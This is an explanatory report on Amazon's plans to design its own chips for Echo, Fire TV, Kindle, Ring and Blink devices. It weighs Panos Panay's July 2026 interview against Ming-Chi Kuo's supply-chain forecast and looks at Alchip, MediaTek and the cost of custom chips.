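# Amazon's custom AI chips for its consumer devices

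## Amazon's devices and how a custom chip gets made

Amazon sells consumer electronics under several brands, including Echo speakers, Kindle e-readers and Fire TV players. For most of their history, these devices have run on processors that Amazon bought from chip companies. In the first days of July 2026, two separate sources described Amazon designing such chips itself. Panos Panay, who runs Amazon's devices and services business, told a CNBC podcast that the company already makes its own chips for some products, as Tolomia reported in *Amazon is designing its own AI chips for Echo and Fire TV* (2026). Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst who follows the suppliers of electronics makers, wrote that Amazon will begin moving its devices off processors bought from other companies in 2027, according to Android Authority's *Amazon could pull an Apple for its next-gen Kindle and Fire TV* (2026). Kuo was describing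 chips that nobody outside the project has seen, whereas Panay was talking about products already on sale. Tom's Guide's *Amazon could follow in Apple's footsteps by building its own processors* covered both accounts. Amazon replied "no comment" when the outlet asked about Kuo's report.

### The devices and their chips

The main chip in devices like these is a system-on-chip (SoC), a single piece of silicon that combines the processor with graphics, memory control and circuits for a screen, camera or microphone. Many newer SoCs also contain an AI accelerator, circuitry built for neural network arithmetic, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. A general processor can do the same calculations, but it is slower and uses more power, which matters in a speaker with no fan or a doorbell that runs on a battery.

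Amazon's recruitment page *Devices Operations and Supply Chain* lists Echo devices, Kindle e-readers, Fire tablets, Fire TVs and a home robot called Astro. Amazon also owns Ring and Blink, which make doorbells and security cameras. These products have little in common in what they need from a chip.

An Echo speaker's chip has to monitor several microphones all day for the word that wakes the assistant and pick out a voice from music and kitchen noise. The Echo Show models add a screen and a camera, so their chips also have to process images. Futurum Group's *Amazon’s AZ3 Chips Help Advance Voice-First AI Agentic UX* says that designing its own Echo chips lets Amazon tune them for audio, language and sensor work.

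Fire TV players must decompress high-resolution video in real time, in every format the streaming services use and with the copy protection that film studios demand. Dedicated circuits do most of this, so the processor beside them can be cheap. Ring and Blink cameras compress video instead. In battery-powered models, the chip must wake almost at once when something moves, clean up the picture, send it over Wi-Fi and go back to sleep.

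A Kindle needs very little processing power. Its screen holds a page without electricity, so the chip can sleep between page turns. The chip mainly needs to use little power on standby and include a controller for electronic ink. Fire tablets need much more processing power because they run games and ordinary apps, and their chips resemble those in inexpensive phones.

Several companies have supplied the chips in Amazon's devices. Taiwan's MediaTek has provided the processors for most recent Fire tablets and Fire TV Sticks and for many Echo speakers, and Android Authority names it as a supplier that could lose business. Qualcomm, the American company best known for phone chips, supplied the processor for the first Fire TV box in 2014 and still supplies chips for some Amazon devices, Tolomia notes. Kindles ran for years on processors from Freescale and its later owner NXP before Amazon turned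 to MediaTek, and the Fire TV Cube has used chips from Amlogic. Not every Amazon product has relied on bought-in chips, though. Blink began as a chip company, Immedia Semiconductor, whose founders moved into cameras using their own low-power video chip.

Most of these families use the voice assistant Alexa. Alexa+, the newer version built on generative AI (the technology behind chatbots), became generally available in the United States in 2026. Tolomia describes an assistant that adapts to a person's habits over time and is meant to link Ring doorbells, Echo speakers and Fire TVs into one system.

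A shared assistant gives Amazon a reason to want similar AI hardware in many products. At a launch event in September 2025, Amazon introduced Echo speakers with its own chips, while Ring and Blink announced cameras with new AI features, according to TechInsights' *Amazon's AI Edge* (2025). AI features can run on a remote server or in the camera, so a buyer can't tell from the announcement alone which chip a camera contains.

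A chip that suited all the device families would include parts that some of them never use, such as a video decoder in a Kindle or an electronic-ink controller in a television. Some devices can share a chip. The Echo Studio speaker and two Echo Show screens use the same Amazon chip, according to the list in Tom's Guide. But replacing the processors in everything from doorbells to tablets would probably take several designs, and Amazon would have to pay for each.

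### From specification to finished chip

A custom chip starts as a specification. The device team sets out what the product must do, what it may cost and how much power it can use. Chip architects turn those requirements into a list of blocks, specifying the number of processor cores, the amount of on-chip memory and the speed of the accelerator. For a consumer SoC, this typically takes three to six months. The architects also have to predict what software the chip will run when it reaches customers, because that software doesn't exist yet. If they underestimate the size of future AI models, the accelerator will be too small or the memory link too slow, and a later update can't fix either problem.

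In the next stage, front-end design, engineers describe the chip's logic in a specialised programming language, stating what each block does with its inputs on every tick of the clock. They then simulate the design against a very large number of test cases, because a fault that takes an afternoon to fix at this stage can take months to fix later. This checking usually takes more effort than writing the logic. Software then converts the description into a network of logic gates, the basic switches that make up every digital chip. Front-end design commonly takes nine to fifteen months for a new chip of moderate complexity, and much less for a revision of an old one.

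Hardly any company designs every block itself. Arm, a British firm, licenses processor cores to most of the industry, generally for an upfront fee and a royalty on each chip sold. Other firms license designs for graphics, memory controllers, and USB or display connections. Licensing saves years of work, and an Arm core also runs the operating systems and apps already written for Arm devices. So a company that designs its own SoC often designs only the arrangement of the blocks and one or two blocks that set the product apart, such as the AI accelerator or the audio circuits, and licenses the rest.

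In back-end design, engineers rely heavily on software to turn the network of gates into a physical layout. They place many millions of gates, wire them together in a dozen or so layers, and distribute power and the clock signal. They must show that every signal arrives on time across the range of temperatures and voltages the device will encounter, and that the layout follows the factory's rules about how narrow and how close the wires may be. Those rules are specific to one factory process, so a company that changes manufacturer has to redo much of this work. The stage takes perhaps six to nine months and overlaps with the end of the front-end work. Many device companies hire a specialist, such as Alchip, the Taiwanese company in Kuo's report, because they may need the people and tools for this stage only once every year or two.

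Tape-out is when the design team sends the finished chip layout to the factory. The name comes from the magnetic tapes that once carried the layout. The factory, often run by Taiwan's TSMC, makes a set of masks, the stencils through which light prints the pattern onto silicon wafers. A mask set costs from around a million dollars for older processes to tens of millions for the newest. If a serious fault is found after tape-out, the company designing the chip has to pay for at least some new masks and wait for new wafers.

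A wafer spends roughly two to four months in the factory. Manufacturers then test the chips on it, cut them apart, seal each one in a package and test them again. For Nvidia's data-centre chips, the research group Epoch AI estimates that wafer testing and cutting take one to four weeks, and that packaging, assembly and final tests then take about eight weeks. Those chips need an elaborate package that joins the processor to stacks of memory, so a speaker's chip should take less time. The first samples then go onto test boards, where engineers run the real software, look for faults and measure power use. The product usually goes on sale another four to eight months later.

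With some overlap, this adds up to about two or three years. Nafea Bshara, a co-founder of Amazon's chip subsidiary Annapurna Labs, gave Goldman a similar range of 18 to 36 months for new cutting-edge AI chips in *Inside Amazon's stealthy chip lab powering its $8 billion AI bet* (2025). If Kuo's date is right, the first chips were well into design before the first public reports about them, and a chip for products on sale in the first half of 2027 had to tape out by about the middle of 2026.

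### Who designs, who owns, who pays

A device company can get its main chip in three ways, two of which are called "custom." The table gives the usual terms, but contracts vary, especially in the middle column.

| | Buying a finished chip | Having a supplier adapt one | Customer-owned tooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who designs it | The supplier, for the whole market | The supplier, to the device company's requirements | The device company leads, and outside firms do some of the work |
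| Who owns the design | The supplier | Usually the supplier, apart from blocks the device company contributes | The device company, apart from licensed blocks |
| Who pays for the design | The supplier, which recovers the money through the price | Both, by negotiation: a fee, a promise to buy a minimum number, or a higher price | The device company, before it has a single chip |
| Who bears the risk | The supplier if the design fails or sells badly; the device company if prices rise or supply runs short | Both, as the contract divides it | The device company, for faults, delays and weak sales |

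The largest difference is in non-recurring engineering (NRE) cost, the one-time cost of designing a chip and preparing it for production. It covers engineers' pay, design software, licence fees, masks and test equipment, and it stays the same whether the company sells a thousand chips or fifty million. A supplier like MediaTek can spread this cost over many customers, while a company with its own chip can spread it only over its own devices.

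A custom chip saves money only if the company needs enough of them. If the NRE is *N*, a bought-in chip costs *p*, and each additional custom chip costs *c*, including royalties and outside firms' fees, then buying *V* chips costs *pV* and making them costs *N + cV*. The custom chip is cheaper once *V* exceeds *N / (p − c)*. For example, with an invented NRE of $60 million, a bought-in price of $12 and a unit cost of $7, each custom chip saves $5, so the project breaks even at 12 million chips. At 40 million chips, the company has saved $140 million. If the product flops and the company needs only 4 million, it loses $40 million compared with buying.

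The relevant volume is the number of units sold of one design over its life. Using the total for all of a company's devices overstates the case for a custom chip if that total is split among several designs. The company also spends the NRE two or three years before the savings begin, and a supplier that sees a customer preparing to leave may cut *p* in the meantime. The calculation also leaves out reasons for a custom chip that are unrelated to unit cost, such as a feature that no supplier offers, or control over how long a chip stays in production and gets software support.

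A device company can compromise by having a supplier adapt a chip. The supplier starts from a design that already works and adds features such as an AI accelerator or extra microphone inputs, so the extra NRE is smaller and the schedule is shorter. But the price still includes the supplier's margin, and the device company can't easily take the design to another firm. Outsiders can't easily tell an adapted chip from one the device company designed entirely itself, because both can carry the company's name.

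Kuo uses the term customer-owned tooling (COT), which Tom's Guide renders as "customer-owned model". Chip engineers have traditionally used it for a customer that also does its own back-end design and deals directly with the factory. In Kuo's account, Amazon leads the project while Alchip does the back-end design and testing, so the term applies in a looser sense, in which the device company leads and owns the design and pays others for manufacturing and related services. The term tells us who owns the design, but not how many of its blocks Amazon's engineers designed themselves or how many of those engineers the project needs.

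### The data-centre chips

Amazon already runs a very large chip business that is easy to confuse with its device chips. In 2015 the company paid $350 million for Annapurna Labs, an Israeli start-up that veterans of Intel and Broadcom had founded four years earlier. According to Goldman, Annapurna first built chips to speed up storage and network traffic for Amazon Web Services (AWS), the division that rents out computing power. Graviton, a general-purpose server processor, followed in 2018. Inferentia, for inference (running finished AI models), came in 2019, and Trainium, which can both train and run AI models, in 2020. AWS extended the line on 1 December 2026, when it announced Trainium3SR for faster inference, as Dotson reported in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (2026).

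These chips go into servers, where each can draw hundreds of watts and customers rent them by the hour. A Fire TV Stick's chip has to run on a few watts in a product that may sell for under $50. Only some of the skill in making server chips carries over to device chips, but some of the same contractors may also work on both. Epoch AI describes Trainium as Annapurna's work, with support from outside design firms such as Marvell and Alchip. If Kuo is right about Alchip, Amazon has chosen a company for its devices that it already knows from its server chips.

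The revenue figures in stories about "Amazon's chips" are for its data-centre chips. Schultz, in *How Amazon became one of the world’s top chip companies*, an article on Amazon's own site, puts that business at an annual revenue run rate of more than $25 billion, including Trainium, Graviton and the Nitro system, which handles networking and security. A run rate is the current pace of sales projected over a year. EconoTimes' *Amazon Reports $25 Billion Chip Pace* (2026) still gave $25 billion at the end of October, after the third-quarter results. For comparison, AWS sales in that quarter were equivalent to $184 billion a year (Amazon, 2026).

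That run rate needs careful interpretation because Amazon mostly rents out its chips, while Nvidia sells them. Earlier in 2026, when the run rate was just over $20 billion, chief executive Andy Jassy said in remarks published by Amazon (2026) that it would be about $50 billion if the unit sold that year's chips to AWS and other buyers. These figures don't measure the device chips. Tolomia treats Amazon's consumer chip work as separate from the cloud operation, and Amazon sells the Echo as a whole speaker, so the chip inside brings in no revenue of its own.

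A conversation with Alexa uses both kinds of chip. In November 2020 Amazon moved part of the assistant's computing from Nvidia's chips to its own to make it faster and cheaper, according to The Star's *Amazon shifts some voice assistant, face recognition computing to its own chips* (2020). Those chips sat in data centres, where servers worked out the answer to a question and turned the text into speech. The phrase "Alexa runs on Amazon's own chips" could therefore refer to chips in a data centre or in the speaker itself.

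## What Amazon's devices chief said in July 2026

Panay gave his interview to CNBC's podcast "The Tech Download", and Arjun Kharpal wrote it up for the network. Kharpal opens by reporting that Amazon is focusing on chips for its "critical" consumer devices, according to Techmeme's *An interview with Amazon SVP of Devices Panos Panay*. Other outlets retold the interview over the next day or so, each quoting a slightly different part. Only a few of the quoted sentences are about chips.

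Panay's broadest claim is in Tolomia, where he says that Amazon makes "our own end-to-end silicon for the devices that we ship". That can't be true of everything Amazon sells, because many of its devices run on other companies' processors. Tom's Guide quoted a narrower version, in which end-to-end silicon is the focus for "some of the more critical devices right now". The narrower version is the better guide to what he meant, because it matches the word CNBC chose for its opening line and fits the short list of products he gave (the Echo Show 8, the Echo Show 11 and Fire TV). He doesn't seem to have explained what makes a device critical.

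Amazon had already announced the two Echo Shows in September 2025, among four Echo devices with its custom AZ3 and AZ3 Pro chips, as PPC Land reported at the time. Tolomia's description of Panay as confirming Amazon's chip strategy "for the first time" therefore somewhat overstates what was new. Fire TV was less expected, since the September chips were for Echo devices. However, Fire TV is a range of sticks, boxes and televisions, and none of the outlets reported which model Panay meant. His statement would be true if only one Fire TV product had an Amazon chip and the rest still used MediaTek's.

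### The reasons he gave

Panay bases his argument for custom chips on what he calls an "ambient experience in the home", meaning technology that stays in the background and responds to speech and context, so people don't have to open an app. To deliver that "in the most secure way", he said, Amazon has to think about how the hardware comes together from end to end. 金融界's *亚马逊(AMZN.US)硬件掌门人曝光自研AI芯片布局 Echo、Fire TV及未来设备将全线“换芯”* (2026), an article on a financial news site, has a longer version of the quotation in Chinese, in which he also mentions a seamless fit between hardware and software.

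He had been talking about ambient technology for some time. Fortune (2025) reported him telling a conference in San Francisco that fatigue with "doom scrolling" was opening the way for it, and Advisor Perspectives (2025) noted that his predecessor, Dave Limp, had explored the same idea at Amazon. Limp's devices ran mostly on chips bought from other companies, so the ambition to build ambient technology can't by itself explain why Amazon needs its own chips.

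Apple's executives have explained the missing step more clearly. In 2021 AppleInsider reported comments by John Ternus, then Apple's head of hardware engineering. He said that when one company designs the chip and another designs the product, the chip team has its own priorities and the product team has to make the result work. Apple instead began designing the chip for its new MacBook Pro while it was still deciding what the computer should be. An Echo team with its own chip designers could do the same, for example by asking for better microphone processing two years before the speaker goes on sale. It could also get some of that benefit by paying a supplier to adapt a chip.

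It is unclear whether Panay made the Apple comparison himself. The News International's *Amazon building more devices with in-house AI chips, says executive* (2026) attributes it to him, while 金融界 makes the comparison in its own words. The quotation in Tom's Guide includes the phrase "to your point", so he was at least partly agreeing with something the interviewer had said.

None of these outlets quotes Panay on cost, which is central to Kuo's explanation. This is weak evidence against that explanation, because an executive promoting a premium smart display has little reason to mention cheaper parts.

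### Qualcomm and the portable devices

Amazon is keeping outside suppliers, at least for now. Tolomia states this without attributing it to Panay. The News International reports that he admitted Amazon still depends on Qualcomm and others for some devices. According to 金融界, he added that Amazon *will continue* to use chips from companies such as Qualcomm. Amazon could buy from Qualcomm today and still plan to replace every processor, but a commitment to keep buying would be harder to reconcile with that plan. None of the three reports quotes him directly, so the Chinese phrasing is not reliable evidence of such a commitment.

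Panay said more about new products, describing a "whole roadmap of on-the-go devices" that would take in information and respond to speech through the day, at home or at work. He told listeners "you won't have to wait long". Amazon already has one such product through its 2025 purchase of Bee, which makes a $49.99 wristband that answers questions and drafts notes. Advisor Perspectives reported in October 2025 that Amazon was also working on earbuds and smart glasses that use Alexa. Panay was cautious about what people will eventually want, and advised being "super skeptical" of anyone who claims to know what future AI devices are. He said he had a lab full of such devices.

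None of the outlets reports him saying whose chips the portable devices will use. He discussed the devices and Amazon's own chips in the same interview, but a first wristband or pair of glasses may not sell enough units to justify a custom chip. Qualcomm is also an obvious candidate. Its chief executive, Cristiano Amon, had said on the same podcast a month earlier that Qualcomm was helping to develop 40 new AI devices, according to 金融界. It isn't public whether any of the 40 is Amazon's.

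### What "end-to-end silicon" could mean

Chip engineers have no agreed definition of "end-to-end silicon". Amazon has no chip factory, so "make" can't mean manufacture, but its engineers could still have a wide range of roles.

| What Amazon does | What other companies do | Does this fit Panay's words? |
|---|---|---|
| Specifies what the chip must do | A supplier designs the chip and a factory makes it | Barely: "our own" would mean "made to our order" |
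| Designs one or two blocks, such as the AI accelerator | A supplier builds those blocks into its own SoC | Yes, but "end-to-end" would be a stretch |
| Leads the front-end design and owns the result | Licensors provide processor cores and other blocks, and a contractor does the back-end design | Yes |
| Does both the front-end and the back-end design | Licensors provide some blocks | Yes |
| Designs all the logic, including the processor cores | A factory makes the chip | Yes, but very few companies attempt it |

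His words rule out only a standard chip that Amazon buys unchanged. He may not have been talking about how the design work was divided. He could have used "end-to-end" to mean that one team planned the chip, casing, software and online service together.

Panay used similar language in January 2026 on a podcast hosted by Rene Haas, the chief executive of Arm. In Arm's *Tech Unheard episode 12*, he recalled the first Surface, the tablet he built at Microsoft, as an early case of "laying down the silicon all the way through the software". Nvidia, where Haas worked at the time, supplied that tablet's processor, and Panay mentioned the partnership later in the conversation. So he has used chip-to-software language about a product with a chip from another company. He didn't call the Surface chip Microsoft's own, though, and "our own" is probably the more informative part of what he told CNBC.

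Panay did not name any blocks of the chip, but Johny Srouji, Apple's chip chief, did when he described his company's work in the AppleInsider article. He said Apple started "with the CPU first", then moved on to graphics, signal processing and the display engine. Outsiders can check a statement like that, because engineers can examine a chip and see whether it contains a standard Arm core or something else.

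The difference affects how big a step Kuo is describing. If Amazon already leads and owns the design of its Echo chips, moving more products to the same arrangement would repeat work its engineers have already done. If the current chips are a supplier's design with an Amazon accelerator added, Amazon's devices business would be taking on a new kind of project. The interview is compatible with both possibilities.

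### How two stories became one

In these accounts of the interview, Panay doesn't mention four details that often appear in stories about Amazon's device chips: the 2027 start, Alchip's role, the figure of 40 million chips a year, and the extension to Kindle, Ring and Blink. Android Authority attributes the first three to Kuo, and Tom's Guide attributes the list of products to him. Some write-ups mention Ring, but only as one of the products that Alexa+ is supposed to connect. None of the outlets quotes Panay calling the strategy "AI-first" or describing a pivot, and none reports the interviewer asking about Kuo's report.

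The two accounts came out at almost the same time, and several writers treated them as a single piece of news. The clearest example is TechNews 科技新報's *亞馬遜全面轉向自研晶片搶攻 AI，郭明錤：世芯-KY 獨攬後段大單* (2026), whose headline describes Amazon as shifting "fully" to its own chips. Citing foreign media, the Taiwanese site described independence in chips and a move away from screens as Amazon's most important hardware transformation in 20 years. The claim about the Alchip contract came from Kuo and the description of portable, conversational devices from Panay, but a reader would take both for parts of one announced plan. Android Authority had been more careful, writing that the change would be one of Amazon's biggest in hardware if it happened.

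Begeek's *Amazon veut tout contrôler, jusqu'à ses propres puces* (2026) combined the accounts differently. The French site described Kuo's account of Amazon's plan, then said the shift had already begun, citing the AI chips in Echo and Fire TV devices. That treats chips Amazon announced in 2025 as the first stage of a programme that Kuo dates from 2027. This may prove true, but neither man is quoted as saying it.

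*Amazon wants to design in-house chips for Kindles, Fire TV, and Echo* (Mehrotra, 2026) states in its summary line that Kuo's report and Panay's interview "paint a consistent picture" of a company going all in. Panay's remarks are consistent with Kuo's report, but they are also consistent with a much smaller plan, in which Amazon puts its own chips in its better Echo devices and a Fire TV model or two and keeps buying the rest. He would probably have said much the same thing in either case, so the interview makes Kuo only slightly more likely to be right. It does show that Amazon has people working on device chips and a senior executive who wants more of that work, both of which a larger programme would need.

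Panay's statements are strong evidence that Amazon has its own chips. He runs the business, he spoke on the record, and he was talking about products that anyone can buy and take apart, so a false claim would be easy to expose. His statements are much weaker evidence about how the design work is divided or whether the chips save money, since he gave no details that an outsider could test. His silence about future plans is almost no evidence either way. If Amazon does intend to drop MediaTek's processors from 2027, it still has to buy them in the meantime, and announcing the plan on a podcast would not help it negotiate.

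### Amazon's position since July

As of early December 2026, Amazon does not appear to have confirmed or denied a wider replacement. Its only known direct response to Kuo's report is the "no comment" it gave Tom's Guide.

The company has talked about chips often since then, mostly the ones in data centres. In September Amazon (2026) published a history of its chip design based on a talk by Peter DeSantis, a senior vice president. The article describes the development from Nitro to Trainium and explains that customers benefit because the hardware reaches them through the cloud, but a chip inside a speaker doesn't reach them that way.

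Panay was in the news again on 8 October, this time for product design. Low (2026) reported in *Amazon's Panos Panay teases more Alexa-branded devices and a new design language* that more details would follow later that month. On 28 October, Amazon (2026) announced five products "purpose-built for the home", including a 16-inch Echo Show, a bedside clock and a photo frame. The launch did not include the portable devices that Panay had said were not far off.

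The only chip news in the announcement was that the new $99.99 Echo Dot has what Amazon calls its "custom AZ3 silicon". Amazon counts the Dot among its most popular speakers, so it will probably need many more AZ3 chips than before. But Amazon was already using its own chips in the Echo range, so a Kindle or a Ring doorbell with an Amazon-designed processor would be much better evidence for the plan Kuo described.

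## What the supply-chain report said and what suppliers have disclosed

Kuo posted his report on X no later than 2 July 2026. It is a short piece of stock research, and almost every later story about Amazon replacing the processors in all its devices relies on it. The fullest account is 许's article *郭明錤：亚马逊消费电子处理器20年首次转向，放弃外购、自研芯片*, on a Chinese financial news site.

### Kuo's claims

Kuo expects Amazon to stop buying finished processors for its consumer products and adopt customer-owned tooling (COT), in which Amazon leads and owns the designs. He calls this the first major change to how Amazon obtains these chips in about 20 years. That period covers nearly the whole history of Amazon's devices, since the first Kindle went on sale in November 2007.

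The new arrangement is modelled on Trainium, Amazon's data-centre AI chip, according to 许. The products affected are Kindle, Fire TV, Echo, Blink, Ring and other Alexa devices. Fire tablets, which need the most powerful processors of any Amazon device, aren't on that list or the one in Tom's Guide. But they run Alexa, so Kuo may have counted them among the "other" devices.

许 also writes that Amazon currently buys the processors for all these products from other companies. That seems inconsistent with the AZ3 chips in Echo speakers, which the same article describes later. Kuo may have ignored a small exception. Or he may count the AZ chips as bought from outside, since MediaTek helped make the first of them, the AZ1, and an analyst who follows orders through the supply chain would see payments to MediaTek. If he counts them that way, 2027 would bring a real change even for Echo speakers that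 already have an Amazon-branded chip.

Kuo says the change will start in 2027. Eastmoney's *郭明錤：亚马逊消费电子产品转向自研处理器优化成本结构* (2026), a short wire story, adds that Amazon will adopt the new model gradually from that year. Neither account gives a completion date, so a new Kindle with a MediaTek processor in late 2027 would not prove Kuo wrong. "Start" could mean that the first products go on sale in 2027, or that Amazon only then hands the first designs to Alchip, in which case the resulting products would not go on sale before about 2028.

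Alchip is to be the only partner for back-end design and testing. Kuo says it will charge Amazon non-recurring engineering (NRE) fees for each design project and then earn more as the chips ship. The phrase "each design project" suggests that Kuo expects several chips, which makes sense for a product range from doorbells to televisions.

The best-known number in the report is Kuo's estimate of about 40 million processors a year, which applies only once Amazon has converted its whole range. Android Authority's summary says Amazon is "aiming" to ship that many, which makes the estimate sound like a company target.

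Amazon's own counts make Kuo's figure of 40 million believable for most of the company's range. Amazon said in May 2023 that customers had bought more than 500 million Alexa-enabled devices, and in February 2025 it put the number at 600 million, an increase of nearly 60 million a year. This is only a rough check, because both totals are rounded, may include products from other manufacturers, and leave out Kindles. The counts also don't show whether Kuo got his figure from a forecast that Amazon gave a supplier or worked it out himself.

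Kuo explains all this by arguing that spending on AI data centres has used up Amazon's cash and that the company is cutting costs elsewhere.

### How Kuo works, and how earlier forecasts turned out

Kuo became known for forecasting Apple products at KGI Securities in Taiwan, and moved in 2018 to TF International Securities, part of the Chinese brokerage Tianfeng. He calls his research "industry surveys." This kind of work involves talking regularly to people at the companies that make parts, assemble products and test chips, and comparing what they say.

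The method works because a device company has to share its plans for a new chip with suppliers long before launch. It tells a design contractor what the chip is and when it must be ready, and it gives a volume forecast to book factory capacity. Packaging and testing firms need to plan too, and companies that bid for the work and lost know that another firm won it. Each firm sees only part of the project, but an analyst who talks to several of them can work out the schedule and approximate volume.

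Sources of this kind would know more about some of Kuo's claims about Amazon than about others. People at Alchip would know whether it had signed a contract for a device chip, and its competitors might too. They would be less sure that Alchip was the only partner, because Amazon could hire another firm for a different chip without telling them. A plan to convert every product line would be known mainly inside Amazon. Suppliers might have heard of it only as a sales pitch, with Amazon promising later orders of 40 million chips a year in return for a good price on the first job. Suppliers would know even less about Amazon's reasons, though Kuo could have inferred the cash-flow argument from published accounts.

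He has forecast several changes of this type at Apple, and three are useful here.

| What Kuo forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2018: Macs would start using Apple's own processors in 2020 or 2021. In February 2020 he narrowed this to the first half of 2021. | Apple released the first such Macs in November 2020, inside his original window and earlier than his revised one. |
| May 2021: iPhones would get Apple's own 5G modem in 2023 at the earliest. In June 2022 he wrote that the project might have failed and that Qualcomm would supply all the 2023 iPhones. | Qualcomm kept the 2023 models. Apple's first modem arrived in the iPhone 16e in February 2025. |
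| October 2024: the iPhone 17 would use Apple's own Wi-Fi chip in the second half of 2025, and nearly all Apple products would follow within about three years. | The iPhone 17 range had the chip in September 2025. The three years have not yet passed. |

Kuo was right about the direction every time. The modem is the most useful of the three examples because the plan he described was real. Qualcomm told investors in November 2021 that it expected to supply only about 20% of the modems for the 2023 iPhones. The suppliers knew what Apple intended, but nobody could know that the engineering would take two years longer. Good supply-chain research can show that a company is planning something, but the plan can still go wrong.

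The Wi-Fi forecast most closely resembles the Amazon report. Kuo made it less than a year before the product appeared, named a start date, and gave a longer period for everything else. If the 2027 date in the Amazon report refers to products on sale, he published it six to 18 months ahead, when a chip should be far enough along for suppliers to know whether it is on track.

Three well-known cases aren't enough to establish his success rate, and all of them concern Apple, which he has followed most closely for over a decade. His public record on Amazon's devices is much thinner. Apple also tends to follow through on chip projects at great expense, while Amazon's devices business may be quicker to drop one that stops making financial sense.

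### Alchip's accounts

If Kuo is right, Alchip's disclosures are the most likely to reflect it. Alchip is listed in Taiwan, so it must publish its revenue every month, but it doesn't usually name its customers. A contract for Kindle or Ring chips would therefore not appear under Amazon's name.

Amazon's well-documented ties to Alchip come from data-centre chips. Taiwan News describes Alchip as one of the closest chip-design partners of AWS, Amazon's cloud division. Yang and Wu reported in *What are the implications for Amazon purchasing minor share in Alchip?* that Amazon bought about 0.3% of the company for US$16 million in 2024 through a private placement (a sale of new shares to chosen buyers). They took the purchase as a sign of support and of a customer relationship that might last for a while.

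Taipei Times (2024) reported that investors were worried Amazon would move to a different chip or stop using custom ones altogether. Alchip's chief executive, Johnny Shen, said he was confident of at least 30% growth in 2025. Instead, revenue fell by 39% that year to US$992 million, after Alchip failed to win orders from a major customer thought to be Amazon, according to Taipei Times (2026). Alchip's largest customer in 2024 accounted for 60% of sales, or roughly $980 million, while its largest in 2025 accounted for 18%, or about $180 million.

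Given this history, being the "sole partner" for the first device chips would not guarantee Alchip the second generation. If Amazon uses the same arrangement for these chips as for Trainium, it will own the designs and can take the next one to another contractor. It appears to have done something like this to Alchip already.

By May 2026 the relationship had recovered. Shen told reporters at Alchip's annual meeting that the company had "won back this important customer", and Taipei Times reported that Amazon had bought another 557,325 new shares that month for US$75 million, more than four times what it paid in 2024. Alchip was about to start mass production of AI accelerators for the same customer on TSMC's 3-nanometre process, one of the most advanced in use, and that alone would explain why Amazon wanted a closer tie. The larger purchase may therefore not have been preparation for the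 device chips, even though Kuo's report came out about five weeks after the meeting.

Alchip's recovery has come mostly from those accelerators. When it published its 2025 results, Alchip (2026) attributed the fall in revenue to limited production and forecast a return to growth in 2026. In March, AI Gossip (2026), an investor account on a trading platform, passed on a media report that Trainium3 could bring in 75% of Alchip's 2026 revenue. The source is weak, but the figure is consistent with a recovery led by accelerators.

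SETN's *AI ASIC放量！「這大廠」拿下北美CSP大單 目標價上看6850元* (2026) covered Alchip's November call on third-quarter results and reported record revenue and profit from mass production of AI chips. Shen also raised the 2027 forecast to revenue growth of 100% or more, because the company had secured factory capacity and a larger share of customers' orders. The forecast does not confirm Kuo's prediction that the device chips will start that year, because analysts had already linked 2027 to a different product. In October, SETN's *台股遭無差別攻擊跌千點！這檔「IC設計」法人喊買進今跌停 入場時間曝* (2026) reported that they expected explosive growth from a fourth-generation chip on a 2-nanometre process. 黃 (2026), in *亞馬遜AWS擬外售AI晶片！世芯漲停超車聯發科 12檔概念股一次看*, identifies Amazon's 2-nanometre chip as Trainium4. Alchip had not been confirmed as its designer, and foreign investment firms were only hopeful that it would get the work.

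Alchip's sales of device chips would be small compared with these figures, at least at first. If Alchip sold Amazon finished chips at $7 each, the invented unit cost from the earlier break-even example, 40 million chips a year would bring in $280 million, or 28% of its 2025 revenue. But Amazon would reach that volume only at the end of the process. If it needed five million chips in 2027, Alchip would receive $35 million. Alchip expects far more than $2 billion in other sales that year if its 2026 revenue exceeds $1 billion. If Amazon paid TSMC directly and Alchip received only a fee per chip, Alchip's revenue from the device chips would be smaller still.

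NRE should appear earlier, since a customer pays it while the chip is being designed. Alchip (2026) reported strong growth in NRE revenue in the first quarter of 2026, enough to offset part of the fall in its other sales. This is weak evidence of work on device chips due in 2027, which would produce NRE in that period, but so would a new accelerator. According to Alchip's *Net Income Up YoY Despite Revenue Decline* (2026), Shen attributed the NRE he expected later in the year to a 2-nanometre accelerator due to tape out by December. TrendForce described the same schedule. One such accelerator could easily cost more to design than several speaker and doorbell chips together, so the NRE figures can't distinguish between the two explanations.

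Alchip doesn't appear to have publicly confirmed or denied the device contract. Customers usually forbid contractors to discuss their products, so silence is to be expected whether or not the contract exists. Investors seem to care much more about Trainium. According to 黃, in October, three months after Kuo's report, Morgan Stanley listed the events that could move Alchip's business. The list included the AWS conference, the size and capacity plans of Trainium4, and progress with other American customers, but not chips for Amazon's consumer devices.

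### What MediaTek could lose

An analyst who posts on X as Jukan warned that MediaTek and other suppliers of Amazon's device processors could lose significant business, Android Authority reported. He based the warning on Kuo's findings, so his post isn't a second source for the plan. He doesn't seem to have estimated the size of the loss.

MediaTek doesn't publish its sales to Amazon, but an upper limit can be estimated. At the invented $12 price from the break-even example, 40 million processors would cost Amazon $480 million a year. MediaTek's revenue in 2024 was about $16.5 billion, so if it supplied all of those chips, losing that business would cut its sales by around 3%. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because other companies supply some of the chips and real prices, though possibly higher for a tablet, could be much lower for a speaker. The loss would matter more to the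 part of MediaTek that sells chips for televisions, tablets and smart-home products than to the company as a whole, which earns more than half its revenue from phones.

It would also happen gradually, because Amazon keeps some models on sale for years, and each will need its existing processor until Amazon replaces the model. A device with an Amazon processor might also still use the separate Wi-Fi and Bluetooth chips that MediaTek sells.

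MediaTek could have tried to keep the business by designing the chips for Amazon. It has a growing custom-chip operation and has reportedly won a contract to help design Google's next AI accelerator, according to Taipei Times. Shen answers this competition by calling Alchip "neutral" because, unlike MediaTek and Qualcomm, it has no chips of its own to sell. He was talking about AI accelerators, but the argument is stronger for Amazon's devices. MediaTek would be helping to replace its own products, and it would learn what Amazon wanted from a Fire TV chip while selling competing chips to other makers of streaming players.

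As of early December 2026, MediaTek does not appear to have responded publicly to Kuo's report. A supplier has little to gain from discussing a customer that may be leaving, particularly while it is still taking that customer's orders.

### The Qualcomm and Synopsys agreements

Amazon signed two large chip agreements in the autumn of 2026, and both could be mistaken for part of the device plan.

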